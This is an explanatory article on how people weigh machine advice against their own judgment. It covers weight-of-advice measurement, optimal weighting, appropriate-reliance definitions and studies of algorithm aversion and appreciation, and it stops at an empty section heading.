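# How people weigh machine advice against their own judgment

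## How do experiments measure the weight a person gives to advice?

Research on advice taking studies how people combine their own judgment with an outside opinion. That opinion may come from a colleague or an expert, and increasingly it comes from a machine. For example, an image classifier flags a scan, a statistical model forecasts demand, or a chatbot proposes a way to split a pension. The person receiving the advice makes the final decision and has to choose how far to adjust their own judgment toward it. To tell whether people adjust too little and waste good advice, or adjust too much and adopt the machine's errors, researchers first need to measure how much the advice influenced them.

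Most experiments use a version of the judge-advisor experiment, which the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley described in 1995. A participant, called the judge, first answers a question alone. The judge then sees an advisor's answer and gives a final answer, which may repeat the first one, copy the advice or differ from both. The advice can come from a person or software, or it can be a number that the experimenter chose.

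### A single trial

Suppose a judge puts the distance between two towns at 100 kilometres. The advice is 140, and the judge settles on 112. The advice lay 40 kilometres away and the judge covered 12 of them, so the weight of advice is 12/40, or 0.30. In general:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, 1 that the judge adopted it, and 0.5 that the judge split the difference, which here would be 120. Because the measure is a share, researchers can compare tasks in kilometres with tasks in dollars or years. The calculation doesn't use the true distance. The weight would still be 0.30 if the towns were 150 kilometres apart and the judge should have moved further, or if they were 95 apart and the judge should not have moved toward the advice at all. The weight therefore shows how much the advice influenced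 the judge, but whether it deserved that influence depends on how accurate the judge and advisor are.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is then zero. Researchers usually drop such trials. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, this excluded 2.6% of the trials on age and 1.0% of those on trustworthiness. Little data is lost, but the dropped trials matter because a judge who hears their own answer repeated may become much more confident in it. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) argue in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that researchers have focused on best guesses and so understood heeding advice too narrowly, since advice also changes the range of values a person thinks possible.

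The weight is also hard to interpret when the advice is close to the first answer. With a first answer of 100 and advice of 102, a final answer of 103 gives a weight of 1.5, and a final answer of 99 gives −0.5. Neither number describes a decision the judge would recognise making about the advice. Research teams handle these cases differently. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* puts the usual rate of overshooting at about 6% of cases and sets every weight above 1 to 1. The face study discards weights beyond 1.3 in either direction. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* removes the 3% of cases in which the final answer fell outside the interval between the first answer and the advice. Some teams also compute the ratio from absolute distances, so a judge who moves from 100 to 88 after hearing 140 gets the same 0.30 as one who moves to 112, unless the team excludes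 the trial.

Researchers customarily truncate weights to the range from 0 to 1, which can create patterns that are not in the raw data. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the proportion of blue and orange in a moving display by clicking on a scale. A program then offered a recommendation. For most of the session, the recommendations were off by 0.75 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 for the participants' first answers. In one phase, the researchers raised the program's average error to 5 points. The truncated weights peaked at 0 and 1, as if people often ignored the program or copied it. The raw data had no such peaks. About 26% of the weights had fallen outside the range, and truncation had moved them to 0 or 1. Love and colleagues attribute these out-of-range weights largely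 to imprecise mouse clicks when the recommendation was close to the first answer. They suggest plotting each shift against the distance between the first answer and the advice, and taking the slope of the line through the points.

Trials with distant advice dominate the slope. If a judge stays put when the advice is 10 away and moves 60 when it is 100 away, the two weights are 0 and 0.6, and their mean is 0.30. The best-fitting line through zero counts each trial in proportion to the square of the distance, so its slope is 6,000/10,100, or 0.59.

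The method of calculation can change the measured weight substantially. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people forecast municipal quantities with advice labeled as coming from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers controlled the numbers behind all three labels. Averaging the ratios gave weights of 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, respectively, while fitting a slope to the pooled trials gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. The company's AI had the lowest weight by the first method and the highest by the second. Neither set supports a ranking, because the averaged weights did not differ reliably between sources and each source appeared with different scenarios. But when the weight is 0.4 in one paper and 0.6 in another, the difference may come from the calculation, so it makes sense to check that before looking for a psychological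 explanation.

### What an average weight can hide

A mean weight of 0.30 could come from judges who each move about a third of the way toward the advice, or equally from judges who keep their first answer on 70% of trials and adopt the advice outright on the other 30%. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) recount in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that, in four experiments by Soll and Larrick, judges chose one of the two estimates in close to half of the cases, took the plain average in about a fifth, and presumably used some other weighting in the rest. Love and colleagues found much steadier compromise in their colour task, perhaps because the task never varied and participants saw the right answer after every trial.

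An experiment on pensions shows the problem in a more everyday setting. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions left them to choose the investments and bear the risk. Each participant studied a table of past returns and volatility, then divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Participants then saw a recommendation from "an AI system" beside their own allocation, which they could revise. They earned a bonus that depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

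The advice came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, two OpenAI language models that were among the most capable in spring 2024 but that newer models have long since overtaken. The researchers gave each model the same product table 100 times and used its most common allocation. GPT-4 Turbo's allocation was aggressive, with 30% in one very risky product, 20% in another risky one, and nothing in four of the eleven products. GPT-4o's was conservative, with 40% in the two safest products and no more than 10% in any other. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of the two allocations, with or without a short rationale. Including the rationale made no detectable difference.

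This task has no correct portfolio, so the advice can't be scored for accuracy. The nearest substitute is the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return above that of a safe product, divided by the portfolio's volatility. GPT-4o's recommendation had a slightly higher ratio, but the ranking reverses if the products' returns are assumed to be modestly correlated. The experiment therefore measures how far people followed the models but can't determine whether they followed them too much or too little.

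A participant who can change eleven percentages at once may move partly towards the recommendation and partly in some other direction. Choi and colleagues therefore took the part of each revision that went towards the recommendation and divided it by the distance to the recommendation, which extends the usual weight-of-advice measure to many dimensions. Among the 323 people who revised, the mean was 0.51. The other 77 changed nothing, and counting them as zeros lowers the mean for all 400 to 0.41. Neither mean shows that the advice did not move about a fifth of participants at all. The mean among those who revised is useful for understanding how engaged users treat the advice, while a pension provider that wants to predict the effect on its whole membership needs the mean for all participants.

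The design also yields a third figure, from comparing people randomly assigned to two different recommendations. People may change their portfolios on a second look whatever a machine recommends, and a before-and-after comparison counts some of that change as an effect of the advice. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem. Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. The groups' final positions differed by 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), so about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in people's portfolios.

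### When the answer is a choice

Many decisions are choices between separate options, such as whether a radiologist calls a patient back, so researchers can't measure how far a person moves toward the advice. They count answers instead. The simplest measure is final agreement, the share of final answers that match the machine's. A stricter measure is the switch fraction. Among trials where the first answer differed from the advice, it is the share in which the person changed to the machine's answer. This is the reliance level in a judge-advisor experiment with choices.

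Final agreement alone cannot show that advice influenced a person, because two competent parties often agree anyway. Suppose a task has two options, a machine is right on 90% of cases, a person is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72% of cases and both are wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74% before the person sees any advice. Final agreement of 74% would then be compatible with the advice having no influence. In practice, final agreement can be much higher than the switch fraction. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested panels of AI advisors. In one task, participants who faced a unanimous panel ended in agreement with it on 94% of trials, while the switch fraction was 67%. In another condition of the same task, final agreement was 67% and the switch fraction was 21%.

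The same confusion can affect counts of mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and classified their scoring methods. The traditional method counts a person as over-relying if they end with the machine's wrong answer, even if they gave that answer before seeing the advice. A newer method counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. Keeping a wrong answer when the advice was right is under-reliance, and switching from a right answer to wrong advice is over-reliance. About half of the experiments report how often people switched to right advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong.

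Measuring switching also doesn't require a correct answer. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked to an AI assistant that argued the budget was too high, and decided again. The researchers could count switches from approval to rejection without determining what the budget should have been.

Counting switches is still a coarse measure, because a person whose confidence drops from 95% to 55% on hearing the machine's answer has given it a lot of weight but does not switch. Disagreements also become rarer as people and machines get better. The imaginary pair above would disagree on 26 of every 100 trials, and those 26 are probably not typical, since people and machines tend to disagree on unusual cases. Some people also change their minds without being prompted. Love and colleagues guarded against the equivalent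 problem in their colour task by asking for a second answer without any recommendation on a fifth of the trials.

### Answer first or advice first

The weight of advice and the switch fraction can only be calculated if the person answers before seeing the advice, so they need a judgment-first design. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used one. Much real software instead displays its output together with the case. Advice-first experiments copy that arrangement, but they don't show what the person would have said alone, so researchers can't observe the advice's influence on a single decision. They have to infer it from groups, by comparing people who received advice with people who did not, or by comparing people who received different advice.

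Letting people choose whether to see advice also makes its influence harder to measure. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 80 people judge whether two photographs showed the same man, with predictions from the neural network Facenet that were right on 92.5% of the pairs. In some blocks the prediction appeared with the photographs; in others participants could call it up with a key, and did so on 26.5% of trials. They agreed with the AI more when they had asked for its prediction than when it appeared unasked. Asking may not have caused this difference, because people presumably ask when they are unsure, and unsure people have more reason to follow advice. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions.

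More seriously, answering first may change the weight a person gives to advice, since someone who has committed to 100 has a position to defend. Yaniv (2012) argues that holding a prior opinion biases how people weigh the estimates of others. In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) ran five studies comparing people who saw advice before making an estimate with people who saw it after. Those who saw the advice first tended to adjust away from it, so fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of that work, reports that people who judged first were more accurate and less swayed by bad advice, though advice in either order led to better estimates than no advice.

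Research on AI tools also suggests that people use advice differently when they judge first. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which people who saw the AI's recommendation first anchored on it more often, giving answers that were too close to it. Judging first reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations, but it also made experts less likely to use an AI that was more accurate than they were. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and Chappidi, 2022) tested both orders in radiology. Participants who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice took no longer over the task and rated the advice as less useful. The studies reviewed in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* disagree on whether judging first improves final accuracy. A weight from a judgment-first experiment therefore fairly describes people who have already made up their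 minds, but it is an unreliable guide to how people will use advice in a workplace where the machine's answer is on the screen from the start.

### How far people usually move

The best baseline for machine advice comes from studies of advice in general. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. The literature search took place in early 2020, before chatbots were in common use, and most of the advice came from people. On average, participants moved 39% of the way from their initial estimate toward the advice. The description of the advisor mattered most. Participants moved 32% of the way when it suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Their age, sex and culture made no detectable difference.

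The true average may be somewhat lower. Studies usually record a move away from the advice as a zero, which raises the mean, and Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. The 0.41 from the pension experiment is close to their average, but the tasks differ so much that this is only a rough check.

When two estimates are independent and equally good, the best policy is to average them. Judges who typically move less than halfway towards the advice are favouring their own opinion, a habit that psychologists call egocentric discounting and have documented since the 1990s. Psychologists have three main explanations. People know the reasons behind their own answer but can only guess at the advisor's. They may also anchor on their first answer and adjust too little. Or they may think they are better at the task than the advisor.

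An experiment in *Vigilant conservatism* provides evidence against the first explanation, that people favour their own answers because they know the reasons for them. On some questions, the researchers secretly swapped the two opinions, so that participants saw another person's answer as their own and their own answer as the advice. If the explanation were right, participants should have favoured the answer labelled as advice, because it was the one they had reasons for. They still leaned towards the answer they believed was theirs.

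The pension experiment offers some support for the third. 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's recommendation, but the researchers calculated that 3% had actually held such a portfolio. Participants who mistakenly believed this moved about 14% of the way from their original portfolio to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. But Choi and colleagues asked the question only after people had made their final choice, so some participants may have ignored the advice and come to think well of their own portfolio afterwards.

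## How much weight should machine advice get?

On average, participants in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis moved 39% of the way toward the advice they received. Whether that is too little depends on how accurate they were, how accurate their advisors were, and how often both made the same mistake. These facts determine the best weight to give advice on a numerical estimate, and when a person making a choice should give up their own answer. Neither standard depends on whether the advice turned out to be right on a particular occasion, and this causes much of the disagreement about whether people rely on AI "too much".

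### The best weight for an estimate

Suppose a person and a machine estimate the same quantity, and neither tends to be too high or too low. Let sH be the person's typical error and sA the machine's (formally, the standard deviation of each one's errors). Let r be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if the person's error reveals nothing about the machine's. If the person gives the machine a weight of w, the error of the final answer is (1 − w) times their own error plus w times the machine's. The expected square of that error is:

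(1 − w)²·sH² + w²·sA² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sH·sA

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

best weight on the machine = (sH² − r·sH·sA) / (sH² + sA² − 2r·sH·sA)

Bednarik and Schultze derive the version for independent errors, where r is 0 and the formula shrinks to sH² / (sH² + sA²).

If a person has a typical error of 20, a machine has a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent, the best weight on the machine's answer is 400/500, or 0.8. The person's answer still gets a fifth of the weight, even though it is much less accurate, because independent errors partly cancel. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.5, the best weight is 300/300, or 1.0, and the person should adopt the machine's answer. At higher correlations, the formula gives weights above 1. The person and the machine then usually miss in the same direction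 and the person misses by more, so the truth tends to lie beyond the machine's answer, on the side away from the person's.

Suppose that errors are independent and the person uses a weight of 0.37, the average in the meta-analysis for advisors described in neutral terms. Their typical error falls from 20 to about 13. Using the machine's estimate alone would have reduced it to 10, and the best weight would have reduced it to 9. A weight of 0.37 would be right if the machine's typical error were about 26, which would make it less accurate than the person, when it is actually twice as accurate.

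Small departures from the best weight reduce accuracy very little, because the loss grows with the square of the departure. In this example, any weight from 0.6 to 1 does at least as well as the machine alone. Bednarik and Schultze also studied judges who misperceive the difference in ability. In one case, the judge overrates their own relative accuracy threefold, measured by the ratio of the squared errors. The person in our example would then use a weight of 0.57 and have an error of 10.3, still close to the machine's. Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting based on such misperceptions beats plain averaging unless the two parties are nearly equal in ability or the judge badly misjudges the difference.

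Averaging works well for two colleagues of similar skill, but less well for a person and a strong machine. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that taking the better estimate beats averaging once one party's squared error is more than three times the other's, which corresponds to a typical error about 1.7 times as large. The person in our example is past that point, and averaging would leave an error of 11.

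The best weight also rises as machines improve. If a new model halves the machine's error to 5, the best weight rises from 0.8 to 0.94 and the lowest possible error falls from 9 to just under 5. But if a person keeps using a weight of 0.37, their error falls only from 13.1 to 12.7, because nearly all of it came from their own judgment.

All this assumes unbiased errors. If a machine's estimates are always 10 too high and the person knows it, they should subtract 10 before weighting. If they don't know, the same formula works with root-mean-square errors in place of sH and sA, and the average product of the two errors in place of r·sH·sA. No weighting can remove a bias that the person and the machine share equally. Equal and opposite biases cancel when the two estimates get equal weight, which pulls the best weight toward one half.

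### When to accept the machine's choice

With a choice there is nothing to average. If a task has two options and the two parties disagree, exactly one of them is right. Two rates then describe how the person handles disagreement. The hit rate is the share of correct conflicting advice that the person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of incorrect conflicting advice that they accept. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combine these with the accuracy of the person (pH) and the machine (pA), assuming that their errors are independent and that nobody changes an answer the machine agrees with:

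final accuracy = pH·pA + pH·(1 − pA)·(1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − pH)·pA·hit rate

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person rightly holds out, and where the machine corrects the person.

Suppose Anna and Ben are each right 70% of the time and work with a machine that is right 80% of the time. When the machine disagrees with her, Anna accepts its advice 34% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong, the average rates Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. Ben accepts it 90% and 60% of the time. In every 100 cases, each of them disagrees with the machine on 38, and the machine is right on 24 of those. By following its advice, Anna corrects about 8 errors and makes about 3 new ones, while Ben corrects about 22 and makes about 8 new ones.

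| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Final accuracy, machine at 80% | Final accuracy, machine at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.34 | 0.20 | 75% | 79% |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.60 | 83% | 94% |
| Always accepting | 1 | 1 | 80% | 95% |
| Never accepting | 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% |

Ben accepts three times as much wrong advice as Anna and still makes fewer mistakes. He also beats the machine, which Anna doesn't.

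Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out signals from noise, separates two reasons for the difference. Discrimination, written d′, is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Response bias, written c, is a general reluctance or readiness to accept. If z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

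c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive c means reluctance to accept advice. Anna's d′ is 0.43 and her c is 0.63, while Ben's are 1.03 and −0.77. Ben is better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and he is also much readier to accept it. If Anna kept her d′ but adopted the best possible c for it, she would accept 93% of correct advice and 85% of incorrect advice, and her accuracy would rise from 75% to just over 80%. She would get almost exactly the same accuracy by accepting everything, so her own judgment about when to listen adds very little to her accuracy here.

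If a new model raises the machine's accuracy to 95% and Anna's habits stay the same, her accuracy rises by less than 4 points. Her underweighting now leaves her 16 points behind the machine, up from 5. Ben, who used to beat the machine, now does slightly worse than it. With his level of discrimination, he could at best match it to within a tenth of a point.

When there are two options and errors are independent, a person should keep their answer only if they are more likely than the machine to be right on that case. Someone who is justifiably 85% sure should overrule a machine that is right 80% of the time and defer to one that is right 95% of the time. People who can tell which of their own answers are shaky can therefore better judge when to take the machine's advice.

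In practice, a person's errors and the machine's are probably not independent. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where one person had disagreed with a wrong AI answer. A second person, who had not seen that answer, disagreed with it only 47% of the time, which suggests that people and the machine find many of the same cases hard. Such overlap strengthens the case for accepting the machine's advice. It reduces the number of disagreements, but the machine is still right in 10 more of them per 100 cases than Anna is, because that difference always equals the gap in their accuracy. If both were wrong on 12 cases, not 6, the machine would be right in 18 disagreements and Anna in 8. The machine's chance of being right in a disagreement would rise from 63% to 69%.

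A person's final agreement with a machine can show that they follow it too rarely, even when their first answers are unknown. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) show that for two-option tasks, anyone whose final agreement is below 2 × machine accuracy − 100% must do worse than the machine. If the machine is right on 90 of 100 cases, a person who overrules it 25 times can fix at most 10 errors and must add at least 15, so they can't score above 85. They need to agree with it on at least 80 cases to have any chance of matching it. The minimum agreement is 40% for a machine that is right 70% of the time and 90% for one that is right 95% of the time. Anna's final agreement with the 95% machine is 78%, so she would do worse than the machine whichever cases she overruled.

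### Too little reliance or the wrong cases?

A person can lose accuracy by accepting too much or too little advice overall, or by accepting about the right amount in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to measure these losses separately. They start from the reliance level and compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each is right in such circumstances, and picks the answer with the better expected result.

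The rational benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's average score. The rational baseline is the score from always following whichever is better, the person or the machine, and the gap between the two scores is the most that combining person and machine can add. The ideal decision-maker's level of reliance on the machine is the appropriate one. People over-rely if their level is higher and under-rely if it is lower.

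Suppose Anna and Ben are reading scans with the 80% machine. Of their 38 disagreements with it, 10 involve blurred images, on which the person is right 8 times. The other 28 involve sharp images, on which the machine is right 22 times. The ideal policy is to overrule the machine on blurred images and accept its answer on sharp ones. That gives a benchmark of 86%, compared with a baseline of 80%. The appropriate reliance level is 28 in 38, or 74%.

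Anna's reliance level is only 29%. Guo and colleagues would next compare her with an ideal decision-maker forced to accept just as little advice, who would score about 76%. The 10 points between 76% and the benchmark are her reliance loss, and the 1 point between 76% and her actual 75% is her discrimination loss. She accepts so little advice that reading it perfectly would hardly help, so her small discrimination loss doesn't show that she reads it well. Ben's reliance level is 79%, slightly too high, which loses him about 1 point. He loses nearly 2 more by accepting advice in the wrong cases. The framework then divides every loss by the 6 points that combining human and machine judgment could have added. Anna's reliance loss is therefore about 1.6, meaning that she gives up more than the whole benefit of working with the machine.

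Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI whose accuracy was kept close to their own. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it too much, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on questions where they should have kept their own. Warning people to trust the AI less would not have fixed that problem.

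In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a text classifier. The classifier was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people alone. The benchmark was barely above the baseline. The participants' own answers added almost nothing, so the best policy was close to accepting every recommendation.

The size of the discrimination loss deserves some caution. Calculating the benchmark requires knowing how often the machine is right in cases like the present one, but nearly every case in these experiments was unique. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues therefore let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same cases it is scored on, which comes close to giving it the answers. Real people could never reach that standard, and the researchers treat it as an upper bound. They report that their conclusions held in a fairer test that grouped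 similar cases together.

### What counts as appropriate reliance?

Most research on AI advice uses a simpler idea, that reliance is appropriate when a person accepts the machine's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 10 applied this to all final answers and 10 only to cases where the person and the machine disagreed. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which classifies the machine's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

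Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the common definition outcome-graded and raise two objections. First, it makes the appropriateness of a decision depend on information that arrived later, so seeing the best doctor in the world would count as a mistake if the treatment failed. Second, identical decisions can be classified differently. If the machine predicts repayment for two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, accepting the advice was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded definition, under which a person should accept advice whenever they can expect the machine to do better than they would.

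That expectation depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only the machine's overall accuracy can choose either to always follow it or to always use their own judgment, and neither policy can be more accurate than the better of the two. Knowing the machine's particular weaknesses lets them override it where it tends to go wrong, like Fok and Weld's example of a photographer who leaves a camera on automatic exposure except in snow.

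The common definition can also lead to the wrong correction. Imagine that Carl is as accurate as Anna and Ben and uses the 80% machine, but accepts 80% of conflicting advice at random. His accuracy is 78%, and he could reach 80% by accepting all the advice. Yet of his 16 errors when he and the machine disagree, 11 come from accepting wrong advice and 5 from rejecting right advice. Counting errors suggests that he over-relies and should be more sceptical, which would make him less accurate. Guo and colleagues find this contradiction in published work. Teams did worse than the AI alone, and so apparently relied on it too little, but most of their loss in accuracy came from accepting its mistakes.

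Single scores built on the definition have similar problems. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) proposes an Appropriate Reliance Ratio, which is in effect the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. Anna scores 1.7 and Ben 1.5, so the less accurate person gets the higher score. Someone who accepted 5% of correct advice and 1% of incorrect advice would score 5 while hardly using the machine. Scores that pool the two kinds of success can rise even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad, as appropriate reliance did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Schoeffer and colleagues suggest calling it over-reliance when people's final rate of agreement with the machine is higher than its accuracy. But if a machine is right 70% of the time, a person who can't tell its good advice from its bad will be right in 58% of cases by agreeing with a random 70% of its answers, and in 70%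 of cases by agreeing with all of them.

The best defence of the common definition comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They count only cases where the person and the machine disagree, and they measure relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately. In a two-option task, these are the hit rate and 1 minus the false alarm rate. Both are worth measuring because someone who improves on both becomes more accurate, however accurate the machine is.

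Schemmer and colleagues also make an ethical argument. A physician who would have found a cancer but missed it because of a machine's wrong advice has failed differently from one who would have missed it anyway. If that is right, errors the machine causes should count for more than errors it fails to prevent. How much more is a matter of judgment. With the 80% machine, Ben's habits are better than Anna's unless an error the machine causes is more than 2.4 times as bad as one it fails to prevent. With the 95% machine, the figure is 11.4, so a preference for caution is much harder to defend.

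Raees and Papangelis argue, more strictly, that following an accurate system on every case may raise performance but is not appropriate, because users are merely complying. This objection is reasonable if the person's job is to catch the machine's errors, but weaker as a claim about how much weight the advice deserves. Schemmer and colleagues concede that if a machine's errors are undetectable, people should always follow whichever party is better on average. In Fok and Weld's extreme case, a person is right 60% of the time and a machine is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who accepts the machine's answer has acted sensibly, even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

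One difficulty with strategy-graded standards is that someone must decide which cases the machine's accuracy refers to. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a support vector machine, an older kind of text classifier, that was 86% accurate. But the researchers selected the 16 reviews so that its advice was right on 8 and wrong on 8. When correct advice conflicted with their own judgment, participants who saw it without explanations accepted it 30% of the time. The researchers call this under-reliance, which it would be if the classifier were right 86% of the time. On these 16 reviews, though, following every recommendation would have produced 50% accuracy, and participants were 55.5% accurate on their own.

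The participants had not been told either accuracy figure, so it is hard to say how much weight they should have given the advice. It is easier to judge how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice. They rejected 72% of the incorrect advice, and the researchers took this as a sign that they could recognise it, but they also rejected 70% of the correct advice.

### When no answer is correct

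A standard for weighing machine advice is possible even when outcomes are uncertain. Nobody can know in advance whether a particular borrower will default, but the results of many loans show how accurate the lender and the machine are, and therefore how much weight the machine's advice should get. Setting a standard is difficult for what psychologists call judgmental tasks, because they depend on values or taste and have no demonstrably correct answer.

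In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the conditions. As in the pension experiment, this result can't show that people gave the advice too little weight, because there was no right amount to donate.

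Some researchers judge advice by its fit with the person instead of its accuracy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose between AI advisors whose recommendations and values match their own to different degrees. Fit is worth studying for personal and moral questions, but it is a poor substitute for accuracy if it only means agreement with what the person already thinks. By that measure, an advisor that repeated every user's first answer would be perfect, even though its advice would never change anyone's answer.

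Parts of such decisions can still be judged right or wrong. Some savers in Choi and colleagues' experiment wrongly thought their own portfolio beat the AI's on both return and risk. If a saver first decides how much risk to take, the expected return at that level of risk is an estimate like any other, and a more accurate machine deserves more weight on it. How much risk to accept remains the saver's decision, and a machine's accuracy can't determine how far its advice should change that decision.

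## Do people treat machine advice differently from human advice, and does the task matter?

Other things being equal, equally accurate forecasts from a program and a colleague deserve the same weight. But people seldom know how accurate an advisor is, and one of the few clues they have is whether it is a person or a machine. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people give advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more. Influential experiments have found both, partly because participants in different experiments made different comparisons, and partly because people trust machines with some tasks more than others.

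### Two findings that seemed to conflict

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey argued that people are averse to machine advice. In one of their experiments, participants and a statistical model both estimated how US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. Some participants first saw how well the model, the human forecasts, or both had performed, while a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate on average than a single participant, but people who had seen its mistakes chose it less often, and they were more forgiving of their own mistakes.

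Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that later papers often cite Dietvorst and colleagues' result as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, when it concerns people who have watched a machine make mistakes. Participants in the control groups, who had seen no track record, either preferred the model or were indifferent.

Logg and colleagues ran experiments on people who had seen no errors. In one, 202 people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph, saw the same advice of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guesses. One group read that 163 was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment, and the other read that an algorithm had calculated it from such participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged 415 people's guesses. The advice was one pound off the man's actual weight. The mean weight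 of advice was 0.45 in the group told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 in the group told it came from people.

The gap was similar when 215 people forecast where songs would place on the Billboard Hot 100, with weights of 0.37 for the algorithm's advice and 0.21 for human advice. When 286 people predicted how a fictional man or woman would rate a possible date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. In both cases the advice was again an average of earlier participants' answers. Logg and colleagues then showed the dating materials to 119 researchers, mostly from a mailing list for the study of judgment, and asked them to predict the result. The researchers expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it about 0.11 less.

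In the photograph experiment, the two labels described much the same calculation, so the word "algorithm" itself seems to have made the advice more credible. Participants probably took the word to mean arithmetic. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42% mentioned mathematics, equations or calculation, the most common kind of answer. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people treat a chatbot that writes in sentences and sometimes makes things up.

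### Compared with whom?

Much of the apparent conflict between findings arises because studies compare the machine with different alternatives. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues' study, without any information about past performance. Participants chose in advance which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

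The two groups had similar confidence in the model, with an average rating of 3.80 among people comparing it with another participant and 3.72 among people comparing it with themselves. But people had more confidence in their own estimates (2.86) than in another participant's (2.53), so the preference for the model was smaller when the alternative was their own estimate. The size of the preference is also not very stable, since Dietvorst and colleagues' control group had been roughly indifferent with the same materials.

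People move about a third of the way toward a human's advice, so someone who moves only that far toward a machine's answer is not necessarily averse to machines. An experiment can separate distrust of the machine from attachment to one's own answer only if it includes a human advisor for comparison. The pension portfolio experiment did not, so the low average weight its participants gave the machine's advice is not evidence of algorithm aversion.

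Most people also preferred the algorithm when offered both advisors at once. In another version of the photograph task, Logg and colleagues let some participants choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm. Among participants who had no choice, the weight on advice was 0.50 when it came from the algorithm and 0.35 when it came from another participant.

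Another experiment by Logg and colleagues shows that people can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still underweight it more. They told 671 participants exactly where the advice came from. The human advice was the guess of one person drawn at random from a pool of 314, while the algorithm's advice drew on all 314 guesses. The best weight for one stranger's guess is about 0.5. If the guesses are equally good, the formula for the best weight gives 314/315, or almost 1, for an average of 314 guesses, even when everyone shares the same bias. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24, which was 0.26 too low, and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, which was 0.66 too low.

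### Which tasks favour the machine?

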